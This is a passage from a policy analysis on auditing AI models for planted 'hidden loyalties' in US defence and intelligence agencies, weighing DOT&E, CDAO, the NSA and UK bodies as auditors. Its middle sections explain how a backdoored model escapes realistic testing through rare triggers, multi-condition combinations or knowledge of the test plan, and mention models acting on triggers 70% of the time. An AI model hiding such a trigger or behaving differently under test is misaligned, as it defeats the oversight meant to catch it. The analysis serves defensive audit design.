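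The act puts the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer in charge of the Pentagon team. Cameron Stanley, who held that post in July 2026, was promoting GenAI.mil and planning to add models and move it to higher classification levels. He would therefore lead the assessment of a platform he was trying to expand. Edwards reports that Stanley's department was also testing AI agents that could do some of the paperwork for an authority to operate. If such an agent ran on the same model as the system under review, a hidden loyalty in that model could influence both the system and the case for approving it.

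## Testing conditional behaviour in the Defense Department

Unlike CAISI, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, has the power to hold up some purchases until it has finished its work. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter to the defense secretary published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). But DOT&E's methods suit faults that turn up in ordinary use, its legal powers barely cover commercial AI services, and it lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

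### Who tests what

Suppose the Navy buys the autonomous drone that fails to engage its target when it sees a certain visual marker. Developmental testers first work with the programme office and the manufacturer to check whether the drone meets its specification, for example whether it can recognise a vehicle at a set distance. The Navy's operational test agency then has ordinary sailors use it in realistic missions. DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* describes this agency as the Navy's only independent command for operational testing. The other services have their own agencies.

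| Tester | Answers to | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testers | The programme office | Does the system meet its specification? |
| Operational test agencies | The leaders of their service | Can ordinary units use it successfully in realistic missions? |
| DOT&E | The defense secretary, with reports to Congress | Were the tests adequate, and what did they prove? |
| CDAO | The under secretary for research and engineering | Does the AI do its task, and how should others test it? |

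DOT&E mostly supervises tests that the services carry out. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan in writing. Afterwards, the Director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot decide to move beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees have received the same report. It can still go ahead if the report is bad.

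The law also limits the manufacturer's role in the test. The contractor's employees cannot take part, except to the extent that the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain or support the system in combat. A developer that runs its model as a cloud service could argue that this exception covers its engineers. A company that helped develop the system also cannot help set the criteria for judging it. Modelling, simulation and paperwork alone do not count as the required test.

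### Whether DOT&E must check a commercial model

DOT&E has no automatic duty to check a commercial language model that the Pentagon buys as a service. The law requires it to review "major defense acquisition programs", and the ban on further production applies only to weapon systems and missile defence. The U.S. Code (2015) set the threshold for a major programme at $300 million for research and testing or $1.8 billion for procurement, in 1990 prices, and let the secretary adjust these figures. The Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers, worth up to $200 million each, fall below both figures. A chat service also has no production phase to which the ban could apply.

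Such a model can still come under DOT&E in three ways. It may be part of a larger weapon, such as a new bomber, that needs an operational test anyway. The defense secretary can designate a smaller programme as major. DOT&E can also add programmes to its oversight list even when the law does not require it to review them. But the definition of a major programme excludes "highly sensitive" classified ones, which may include some of the intelligence tools that are most attractive to an attacker.

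### The 2025 reorganisation

In a memo of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. The office then had 94 staff, 82 civilian and 12 military, an official told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*). The memo allowed it 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and ended contractor support within seven days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put the number of contract staff at between 100 and 200, many of them from research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

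Other accounts give a larger starting figure because they count posts as well as people. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The official's count of 82 may have left out civilians on loan from the services, whom the Pentagon sent back to their own departments.

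Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that his changes to DOT&E would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the changes would return DOT&E to the role Congress had intended and place more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E adds value but is "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown.

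Critics doubted that the remaining staff could do even the work the law requires. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's former chief scientist, predicted that they would "unquestionably fail at their mission". William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, argued that the services' own testers may lack the influence to get a fault fixed without DOT&E's support. He added that demand for experienced testers would grow as weapons relied more on AI. A former official asked DefenseScoop who had done the internal review and how its writers had arrived at exactly 30 posts.

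The cuts may also have had a less public reason. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said that DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system had helped to trigger them.

### Workload and missing expertise

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, had more to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. They had also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on the contract with IDA, which manages the data. Cuts to secure workspaces made classified programmes harder to oversee. An audit of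 a secret fine-tune would need the same kind of workspace.

GAO also published the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
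| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 posts rather than 126, perhaps because the table omits units that no longer exist. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate would have been an obvious place for work on AI. The cyber team, whose staff are the most likely to have practice in thinking like an attacker, has recovered almost all its posts.

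DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. Even with the shorter list, DOT&E had almost four programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, compared with about two before the cuts.

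New technology is especially likely to go unreviewed. The Pentagon develops some systems through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps and lies outside DOT&E's formal mandate. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. GAO described a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it identified no case of this.

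Congress has pushed back, with limited results so far. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. A statement accompanying the 2026 spending law gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but DOT&E had not submitted the report by May. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

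By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since the reports list the faults of many weapons. But Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the law requires a public version. Without one, a civilian agency or an allied government that uses the same AI model as the Pentagon could miss a warning about it.

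### CDAO's place in the department

CDAO knows more about AI than DOT&E does, but its main job is to get AI into use. It now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes of CDAO told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office had refocused on carrying out Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which gave it seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil.

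Michael's office also includes a "barrier removal SWAT team". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". The team can waive requirements that do not come from statute, so it could not waive the operational tests in section 4171, but it could presumably waive a rule that CDAO had written for language models. As under secretary, Michael therefore oversees the office that deploys the models, the office that advises on testing them and a team that can remove some of the tests.

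Testing may also take too long. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that Hegseth's January memo includes a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement. If the Pentagon must adopt a new commercial model within 30 days of its release, the six-week audit assumed earlier could not finish in time unless the developer handed over the model before release.

The memo does give CDAO one ground for examining favouritism, since it bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. Testers would probably look for open political bias, though the same standard could cover a model that protected one supplier. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the department can measure objectivity easily. In the institute's *Tech leader*, he asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions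 or recommends targets. Paired tests avoid some of this difficulty, because auditors only have to show that the answer changed with the name.

GAO's review did not cover CDAO, so it gives no comparable count of that office's testers. FAS's policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* gives some idea of how developed CDAO's methods were. It describes pilot programmes and urges CDAO to move beyond tests that vendors lead or offices improvise. Its recommendations include red-teaming models before deployment, testing them again after purchase and keeping a shared repository of benchmarks. These steps would help an auditor, but the benchmarks would need to measure favouritism as well as performance.

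Testers also tend to get involved late. In a December 2025 review of the Pentagon's test policies, GAO called testers' current role "reactive" and suggested that better policies could make it proactive. An operational tester who first sees a product after the contract is signed may have no right to its training records or to a version whose layers can be switched off.

### The assessment team and the 2027 bill

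The cross-functional team that Congress required in the 2026 act could fill some of these gaps. The Pentagon was supposed to establish the team by 1 June 2026, but there has been no prominent announcement that it did. It had to brief Congress within 30 days of doing so, and could have given that briefing privately.

Under section 1533, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, the team's members come from the military services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the research and acquisition offices. The list does not include DOT&E, the services' operational test agencies or the NSA, though the secretary can add other offices. The team's purposes include evaluating models and enabling "rapid development or procurement".

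Parts of the framework the team must write would suit a loyalty audit. It must set requirements for documenting how a model was developed, which could give auditors access to training records. It must also explain how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, so a CAISI result could count towards a military approval. By 1 January 2027, the secretary must choose offices to lead on particular uses of AI. CDAO will lead on business systems and issue guidance on commercial models.

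The duty to assess covers only "major" AI systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year and affect either a high-impact information system or one whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil would probably qualify, but an intelligence tool used by 200 analysts would not, even if it determined which suspects their superiors heard about.

The same act addresses some possible principals with a ban instead of testing. Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, with waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban does not cover an American model that a Chinese agent has altered. Section 1512 comes closer to addressing that case by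 ordering a department-wide policy on AI security risks and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

Congress has not yet passed the 2027 act. The House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate's failed to reach the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). Huber (2026) reported in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that members were still negotiating on 28 November. The House bill has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, according to the contents list published by Bill Sponsor. The deputies lost their senior civil service rank in the reorganisation, and GAO had asked Congress to consider whether they needed it. Restoring the rank could help DOT&E in arguments with generals, but it would not bring commercial AI services under the office's review.

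### Why realistic tests miss a chosen trigger

Operational testing means field testing under realistic combat conditions, as PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* summarises the law. It works because the conditions in the test resemble those in the field. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of meeting condition *c*, and *f*(*c*) is the probability that the system fails in it, the overall failure rate is

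Σ *P*(*c*) *f*(*c*),

summed over all conditions. Testers try to choose missions whose conditions occur about as often as they will in war, so that the failure rate they measure is close to the real one. Suppose the drone's camera fails in 5% of dusty flights. By the 3/*p* rule, about 60 dusty flights give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

An attacker who plants a backdoor can deliberately make test conditions differ from wartime conditions. He picks a marker that nobody would put on a test range, so the failure it triggers adds nothing to the measured rate. In war, his side paints the marker on every vehicle it wants to protect, and a drone with a perfect test record fails every time it encounters one.

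Military testers already plan for opponents who jam radios and use decoys. They can predict how jamming will affect a radio from physics and from intelligence about the enemy's equipment. The trigger for a hidden loyalty is harder to predict, because it can be any pattern the model can recognise, and testers can't tell from a drone's design which one the attacker chose. A tester could ask the NSA what markings a foreign army has started to use, but the attacker might not use the trigger marking until the war begins.

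Operational testing could miss a hidden loyalty, because a realistic exercise might include every kind of weather and terrain but no situation in which the manufacturer, or a particular official, stood to benefit.

### An example with ten mission factors

Suppose testers describe each drone mission by ten factors, such as terrain, weather, light, altitude and type of target. Each factor has four possible values, so weather could be clear, rain, snow or dust. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible missions. At one flight a day for 250 days a year, flying them all would take about 4,200 years.

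Testers therefore choose missions that cover many combinations at once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, such as snow with darkness, for a total of 720. Each mission covers 45 of these, one for every pair of factors, so a few dozen well-chosen missions can cover them all. This works well for ordinary engineering faults that need only one or two conditions, such as a camera that fails in the dark when it snows.

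An attacker can require more conditions, such as four particular values together. The testers then have to cover every combination of values for every set of four factors. Any four factors have 4⁴, or 256, combinations, and each mission can cover only one of them, so the plan needs at least 256 missions. With ten factors it needs more, because missions that add missing combinations for one set of four factors will repeat combinations for other sets.

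A plan of 36 missions that covers every pair includes at most 36 of the 256 combinations of any given four factors. An attacker who chose one of the 256 at random would escape detection at least 86% of the time. If he had seen the plan, he could choose a combination it left out and escape every time. The ban on contractors helping to set the test criteria is useful because it may keep the list of missions from an insider at the manufacturer.

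The table assumes that the drone misbehaves whenever all the conditions hold.

| What switches on the behaviour | 36 missions covering every pair | A plan covering every set of four | All 1,048,576 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value, such as snow | Found | Found | Found |
| Two values together | Found | Found | Found |
| Four values together | Probably missed | Found | Found |
| All ten values | Almost certainly missed | Almost certainly missed | Found |
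| A marker that is not among the factors | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Behaviour is harder to find if the drone doesn't always act on its trigger. If it did so 70% of the time, as Lamerton and Roger's loyal models did, a single mission with the right conditions would not trigger the behaviour 30% of the time. Flying each mission three times would reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%.

A simulator could do much better on the first four rows. At one mission a second, it would finish all 1,048,576 in about 12 days. By law, an operational test cannot consist only of simulation, but testers can use a simulator to choose which missions to fly. The simulator would not help with the last row, because no mission would include the marker unless the simulator drew it. Adding an eleventh factor for markings would help only if one of its four values was the right marker or looked enough like it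 to set off the backdoor.

Testers have a better chance of detecting a loyalty, because they can make the beneficiary one of the factors. If the test plan for an intelligence tool includes 50 possible beneficiaries, covering every pair of values takes at least 200 tests, because each beneficiary has to appear with each of the four values of every other factor. Running 200 test flights would be expensive, but having the tool write 200 summaries costs almost nothing, and testers could repeat each one hundreds of times with the names swapped.

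## The NSA as both attacker and auditor

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computers and protects American ones, so its staff have long practice in finding what others have tried to hide. Its mathematicians design codes for the United States and search for weaknesses in adversaries' codes, according to TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?*. Auditing models for hidden loyalties would be part of the protective mission, but the findings would also interest colleagues who spy.

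### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then NSA director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. An NSA study had just identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. Nakasone put the new unit inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with private companies to protect the defence industry.

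*AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) quotes Nakasone's definition of AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". This definition fits a loyalty audit better than CAISI's instructions do, because a model with a hidden loyalty has learned the wrong thing and acts on it. NSA (2024) lists more general formal tasks: detecting and countering AI vulnerabilities, forming partnerships, promoting good security practice, and keeping the agency ahead of adversaries' techniques.

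The centre's published work is mainly advice to people who run AI systems. Its first paper, in April 2024, was for agencies and defence contractors that use AI built by someone else. It recommends examining the list of data sources for such models where one is available, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. Guidance from May 2025 deals with maliciously modified data, and ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that it recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. Both measures would help an auditor trace a poisoned example, provided the developer had adopted them before the tampering.

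Later joint guidance on the AI supply chain warns of hidden backdoors in models and recommends trusted sources and integrity checks, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. Neither measure would catch a loyalty that a trusted developer's own employee had installed. A summary of guidance on AI agents from the Department of War lists misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour among the risks, and notes that opaque systems are hard to audit. In October 2026 the centre, CAISI and others published advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

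The centre said in 2024 that it also planned guidance on model testing and red-teaming. NSA press releases about AI cover papers, events and a podcast, but no examination of a model for planted behaviour. The agency would probably classify such an examination, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none has taken place. Without published results, outsiders cannot measure how well the centre could examine a model this way.

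### Why the NSA is the natural candidate

The NSA has the cleared staff and classified networks that CAISI would have to borrow, and it also has intelligence that could shorten the search. In the earlier example of a tool that protects one name out of 10,000 in reports about bribery, auditors who knew the name needed about 300 queries instead of 3 million. If the NSA intercepted a message in which a foreign officer discussed an engineer he had recruited at an AI company, auditors could learn the protected name, the method of tampering and its approximate date. Nakasone said the centre would be the agency's focal point for using foreign intelligence in this way.

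The agency also has a strong legal position. A 1990 presidential directive made its director the "national manager" for the security of national security systems, which include classified networks. In 2022 President Joe Biden, responding to hacking, authorised the national manager to issue emergency and binding directives to the agencies that run those systems. Nobody has publicly tested whether a directive could order an agency to switch off a model because of its hidden aims. The agency's AI Security Center only gives advice.

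The June 2026 orders strengthened this position. They let the director decide which models count as covered frontier models and gave him a leading role in writing the test methods for national security AI. No civilian body has comparable authority over the models that intelligence agencies use.

### The conflict of interest

One argument against having the NSA audit AI models is that the agency has a reason not to report some of the flaws it finds. It often collects intelligence through flaws in products that its targets use, and many of those products are also sold in the United States. When the agency reports a flaw, the manufacturer fixes it for everyone, including the targets, and the agency may lose a source of intelligence.

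The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose NSA auditors find a phrase that makes a popular open-weight model disclose the documents it is working on. A city government in Ohio uses the model, and so does a foreign ministry the agency has been trying to spy on for years. A public warning would protect the city, but it would also keep the agency from using the phrase to get the ministry's documents.

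An auditor with access to every model also learns how to influence those models. To look for a hidden loyalty, the NSA would study which employees can alter training data, which filters miss poisoned examples, and which planted behaviours its own detectors fail to find. An attacker would want the same information. The agency could use it against a foreign developer, or conceivably to plant a loyalty to the United States in an American model sold abroad. An NSA audit could not rule out the latter, because the model would be loyal to the auditor's own government.

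No public evidence shows that the NSA has planted a behaviour in an AI model, but it has put one model to both defensive and offensive use. It was testing American military defences with Anthropic's Mythos and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, Defense One reports, citing The New York Times. A recently departed official said stopping the work would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

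Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which relays a Financial Times report. It is unclear whether they take part in active operations. The engineers give the agency expert help that an audit of the model would need. But NSA auditors who suspected Anthropic would be investigating a company whose engineers their colleagues relied on every day. The adapted model would also need its own audit, since the adaptation could introduce a fault.

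The conflict may deter developers from submitting models at all. Ropes & Gray warns that companies outside the United States may see submitting models to an American signals intelligence agency as a risk to their data and their own countries' security. A French developer might give its weights to a civilian laboratory but refuse to give them to the NSA. Classified criteria add to the difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the order's process includes nobody with the technical expertise to catch errors. It also complains that the title of trusted partner has no established criteria.

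The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that people will "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI against the law. That check addresses unlawful surveillance, but it would not make the agency report a flaw that it could lawfully keep secret.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

An incentive does not prove that anyone acted on it. The best documented case of how the NSA has behaved under a similar incentive involves Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make keys. NIST included it in a standard in 2006, alongside three other generators.

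The method uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points one can multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but there is no known practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate *sP* and take its horizontal coordinate as the new secret number, *t*.
2. Calculate *tQ*, take its horizontal coordinate, drop 16 bits and release the rest as output.

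Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiplies each candidate for *tQ* by *d*. For the right candidate,

*d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*,

and the horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number. A little more output confirms which candidate was right. From then on the eavesdropper can predict every number the generator produces, and so the encryption keys that depend on them. Anyone without *d* sees an ordinary generator.

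Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated this possibility at a conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. In 2014 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues replaced the published points with their own, for which they knew the secret number *d*, and attacked encrypted connections made with several widely used software libraries. This showed that someone who knew *d* could exploit the weakness in practice. They could not test the original points because they did not know *d* for those.

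Documents leaked by Edward Snowden connected the weakness to the NSA. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that agency memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered it, and described the agency as the standard's eventual "sole editor". The documents also described a programme costing about $250 million a year whose aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption. NIST later released a 2004 e-mail in which a contributor to the standard told a NIST cryptographer that *Q* was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating *Q*.

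Nobody has published *d* or proved that the NSA kept it. The claim that the agency built a backdoor is an inference from the mathematics, the memos and the unexplained points, but most cryptographers consider it sound. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, conceded in 2015 only that the agency's failure to drop support for the method after 2007 was "regrettable".

NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013 and removed it from the standard in a revision completed in 2015. An outside committee that reviewed the affair told NIST it could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. In 2016 NIST published a new procedure for writing cryptographic standards that emphasised transparency and public comment. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the same relationship now exists between CAISI and the AI Security Center. If CAISI adopted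 an NSA test for hidden loyalties without enough staff to check it, NIST would repeat the mistake it made with the generator.

The case also shows that someone else can take over a weakness that its designer expected to control. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q*, and that somebody had replaced that *Q* in 2012. Whoever knew the number behind the new *Q* could read traffic that customers thought was private. A trigger in a model's weights carries a similar risk, because an intruder who can retrain the model might change whom the model serves.

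### The 2013 review group and the merger

After the Snowden leaks, President Barack Obama appointed five outside experts, including a former acting director of the CIA and a former White House counterterrorism chief, to review American surveillance. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also advised against letting one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and said the government should support encryption standards rather than undermine them.

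Obama kept the two posts together, and in 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Mike Rogers, launched a reorganisation called NSA21 that merged the agency's offensive and defensive operations. Supporters argued that the two groups needed the same skills and should share what they learned. The agency never fully implemented the plan, according to RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026). In 2019 it set up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which again gave defence its own leadership within the agency.

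The current director, General Joshua Rudd, is reportedly planning five new organisations, including separate ones for AI and cybersecurity, all due to be fully working by mid-January 2027. Each would have a "mission director" with the effective powers of a deputy director, according to *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that relays American reports. If the AI Security Center moved to the AI organisation, its auditors might share a boss with the people who adapt models for spying. If it stayed with cybersecurity, they would at least answer to someone whose main job was defence. Both mission directors would still report to Rudd.

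### Three replies

Supporters of an NSA audit can answer that attackers make good testers, which has some historical support. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with advice from the NSA, and critics suspected a trapdoor in its unexplained tables. When academic researchers published a powerful method of attack around 1990, the tables resisted it well. IBM's designers had already known about the method and kept it secret after discussions with the agency. But the NSA, though skilled enough to strengthen a product against outsiders, had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. Only a rich organisation could exploit that weakness at the time, but by 1998 a private group could build a machine that broke the standard in under three days.

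The NSA's offensive experience would help most in identifying whom a model might secretly serve and how someone could have planted that loyalty. Hackers know which employees a spy would recruit. They have less of an advantage in interpreting a model's activations, where UK AISI shows clearer public signs of expertise. Greater skill also does not ensure that the agency reports what it finds.

A second reply is that the NSA would be protecting itself, because an agency that depends on a model has a strong reason to search it for a loyalty to Beijing. Senior officials say they would find it much harder to repair flaws in the Pentagon's own systems without Mythos, according to Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*.

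That reason is weaker when the loyalty does not affect the agency's own work. If a model protects one contractor in procurement reports, analysts who use it to find software flaws may never be harmed by it. The NSA could also protect itself by quietly switching to another model while a civilian agency kept using the corrupted one.

The third reply is that the government already has a procedure for weighing the two interests. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, representatives of about ten departments and agencies, with the NSA as secretariat, decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for use in intelligence or law enforcement. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and what the government would gain by exploiting it. If they keep a flaw secret, they normally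 review that decision every year.

The process has led to many disclosures. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, though it did not say how dangerous the rest were or how long it had used the disclosed ones before reporting them. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. The best-known failure came before the government published the charter. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used a Windows flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. The thieves published the tool, and in May 2017 other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts.

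A planted loyalty differs from the flaws this process was designed for:

| Question | Ordinary software flaw | Planted loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who else knows about it? | Perhaps nobody | At least the person who planted it |
| Whom does the government tell first? | The manufacturer, which usually wants to repair it | The developer, which may have planted it |
| How do users get rid of it? | They install a patch | They replace the model, or retrain it and hope |
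| What harm does it do during a delay? | None until someone attacks | Some whenever the model acts on it |

The first row should make disclosure more likely. Let *V* be the intelligence value of keeping a flaw secret, *H* the harm if an adversary uses it, and *p* the chance that one does. Officials who count everyone's losses would keep the flaw secret only if *V* > *pH*. With *V* = 10, *H* = 100 and *p* = 5%, the expected harm is 5, so they keep it secret. A planted loyalty already has a user, so *p* is close to 1, the expected harm is close to 100, and they disclose it. But an agency that bears 5% of the harm and counts only that share expects a loss of about 5, which is less than 10, so it keeps the loyalty secret. The decision therefore depends on whether the other departments hear about the loyalty.

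Agencies might not submit a hidden loyalty for review. The charter treats a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A backdoor that leaks documents would qualify, but if a model quietly favours one supplier, an agency could call it biased rather than vulnerable and never submit it. The charter also exempts some flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or by sensitive operations.

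A warning about a hidden loyalty would be more disruptive than one about an ordinary software flaw, which customers can fix with an update. Researchers in the TrojAI programme found no sure way to remove even a known backdoor, so agencies might have to withdraw a model from thousands of offices. Officials who want AI in use quickly would therefore have a reason to delay the warning that has nothing to do with spying. A workable rule would require the NSA to report any suspected loyalty to a second body at once, with the evidence, before anyone discussed its intelligence value. The agency could still supply names and secure computers for the audit.

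### The British arrangement

Britain never separated its two missions. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which protects British networks and advises the public, has been part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ since the centre opened in 2016, and its head reports to GCHQ's director. This is roughly the arrangement that the review group wanted to end in the United States.

In 2018, GCHQ published its own procedure for handling vulnerabilities. The default is to disclose them, and a senior official, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board that considers difficult cases. The board's disputes go to a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC, who can refer them to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. Defenders therefore have more formal influence than in the American system, but most decisions stay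 inside one organisation, whereas the American process includes departments such as Commerce and the Treasury.

GCHQ has also supervised an audit of a supplier that was itself under suspicion. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined equipment that the Chinese company Huawei supplied for British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its security-cleared staff, an arrangement that a parliamentary committee criticised in 2013. A board chaired by GCHQ's defensive side then took over supervision and published annual reports. In its 2019 report, the board described serious engineering defects and said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because testers could not confirm that the code they had inspected was the code running in the networks. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

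The Banbury audit shows that a signals intelligence agency can publish unwelcome findings about a supplier. But GCHQ had little to lose, because defects in Huawei's equipment threatened British networks and Huawei was not a partner in its operations. GCHQ's incentives would be less clear if it were auditing an American model that British spies used.

Britain has put most of its AI testing in UK AISI, outside GCHQ, although the institute's interim director came from there. The separation is incomplete. British intelligence services gained access to Mythos through the institute, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, citing Axios. If the services came to rely on the institute for access to new models, it would have a reason to avoid offending the models' developers.

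## Auditors who answer to the executive they may need to check

Every American government body that can test a frontier model answers to the president, which creates a conflict of interest separate from the one the NSA has because of its spying. If someone made a model loyal to the president or one of his officials, the auditors would be investigating their own superiors. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman set out this problem in the 2026 commentary that FAI published in two versions. Dillingham and Pimpale are research fellows at FAI, and Bowman was a guest contributor.

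### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch.
2. The executive has great leverage over the companies that build the models.
3. The executive has good reason to look for loyalties to a company or a foreign state, but none to look for a loyalty to itself.
4. The access that lets officials check a model also lets them shape it.

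The executive is responsible for checking models but also has the means and motive to corrupt them, so FAI wants an evaluator outside the executive. FAI accepts that any administration will have views on how models should behave and that it should review the ones it uses. The problem is that officials judge a model by their own standard while the developer's government business depends on the result.

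The claim that only the executive can test AI models is true of American public bodies, but UK AISI tests many of the same American models and does not answer to the president. FAI also says that the executive's evaluations are classified, but CAISI has published some of them.

FAI lists many ways the government can put pressure on developers. The Pentagon awards contracts, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, officials who grant security authorisations decide which products agencies may buy, and the Commerce Department licenses chip exports. Export licensing gives limited leverage, since a developer needs no export licence for chips it uses in the United States. FAI also cites a 2023 executive order as proof that the government can compel access to models. That order required developers to report information, including safety-test results, but not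 to hand over their models, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

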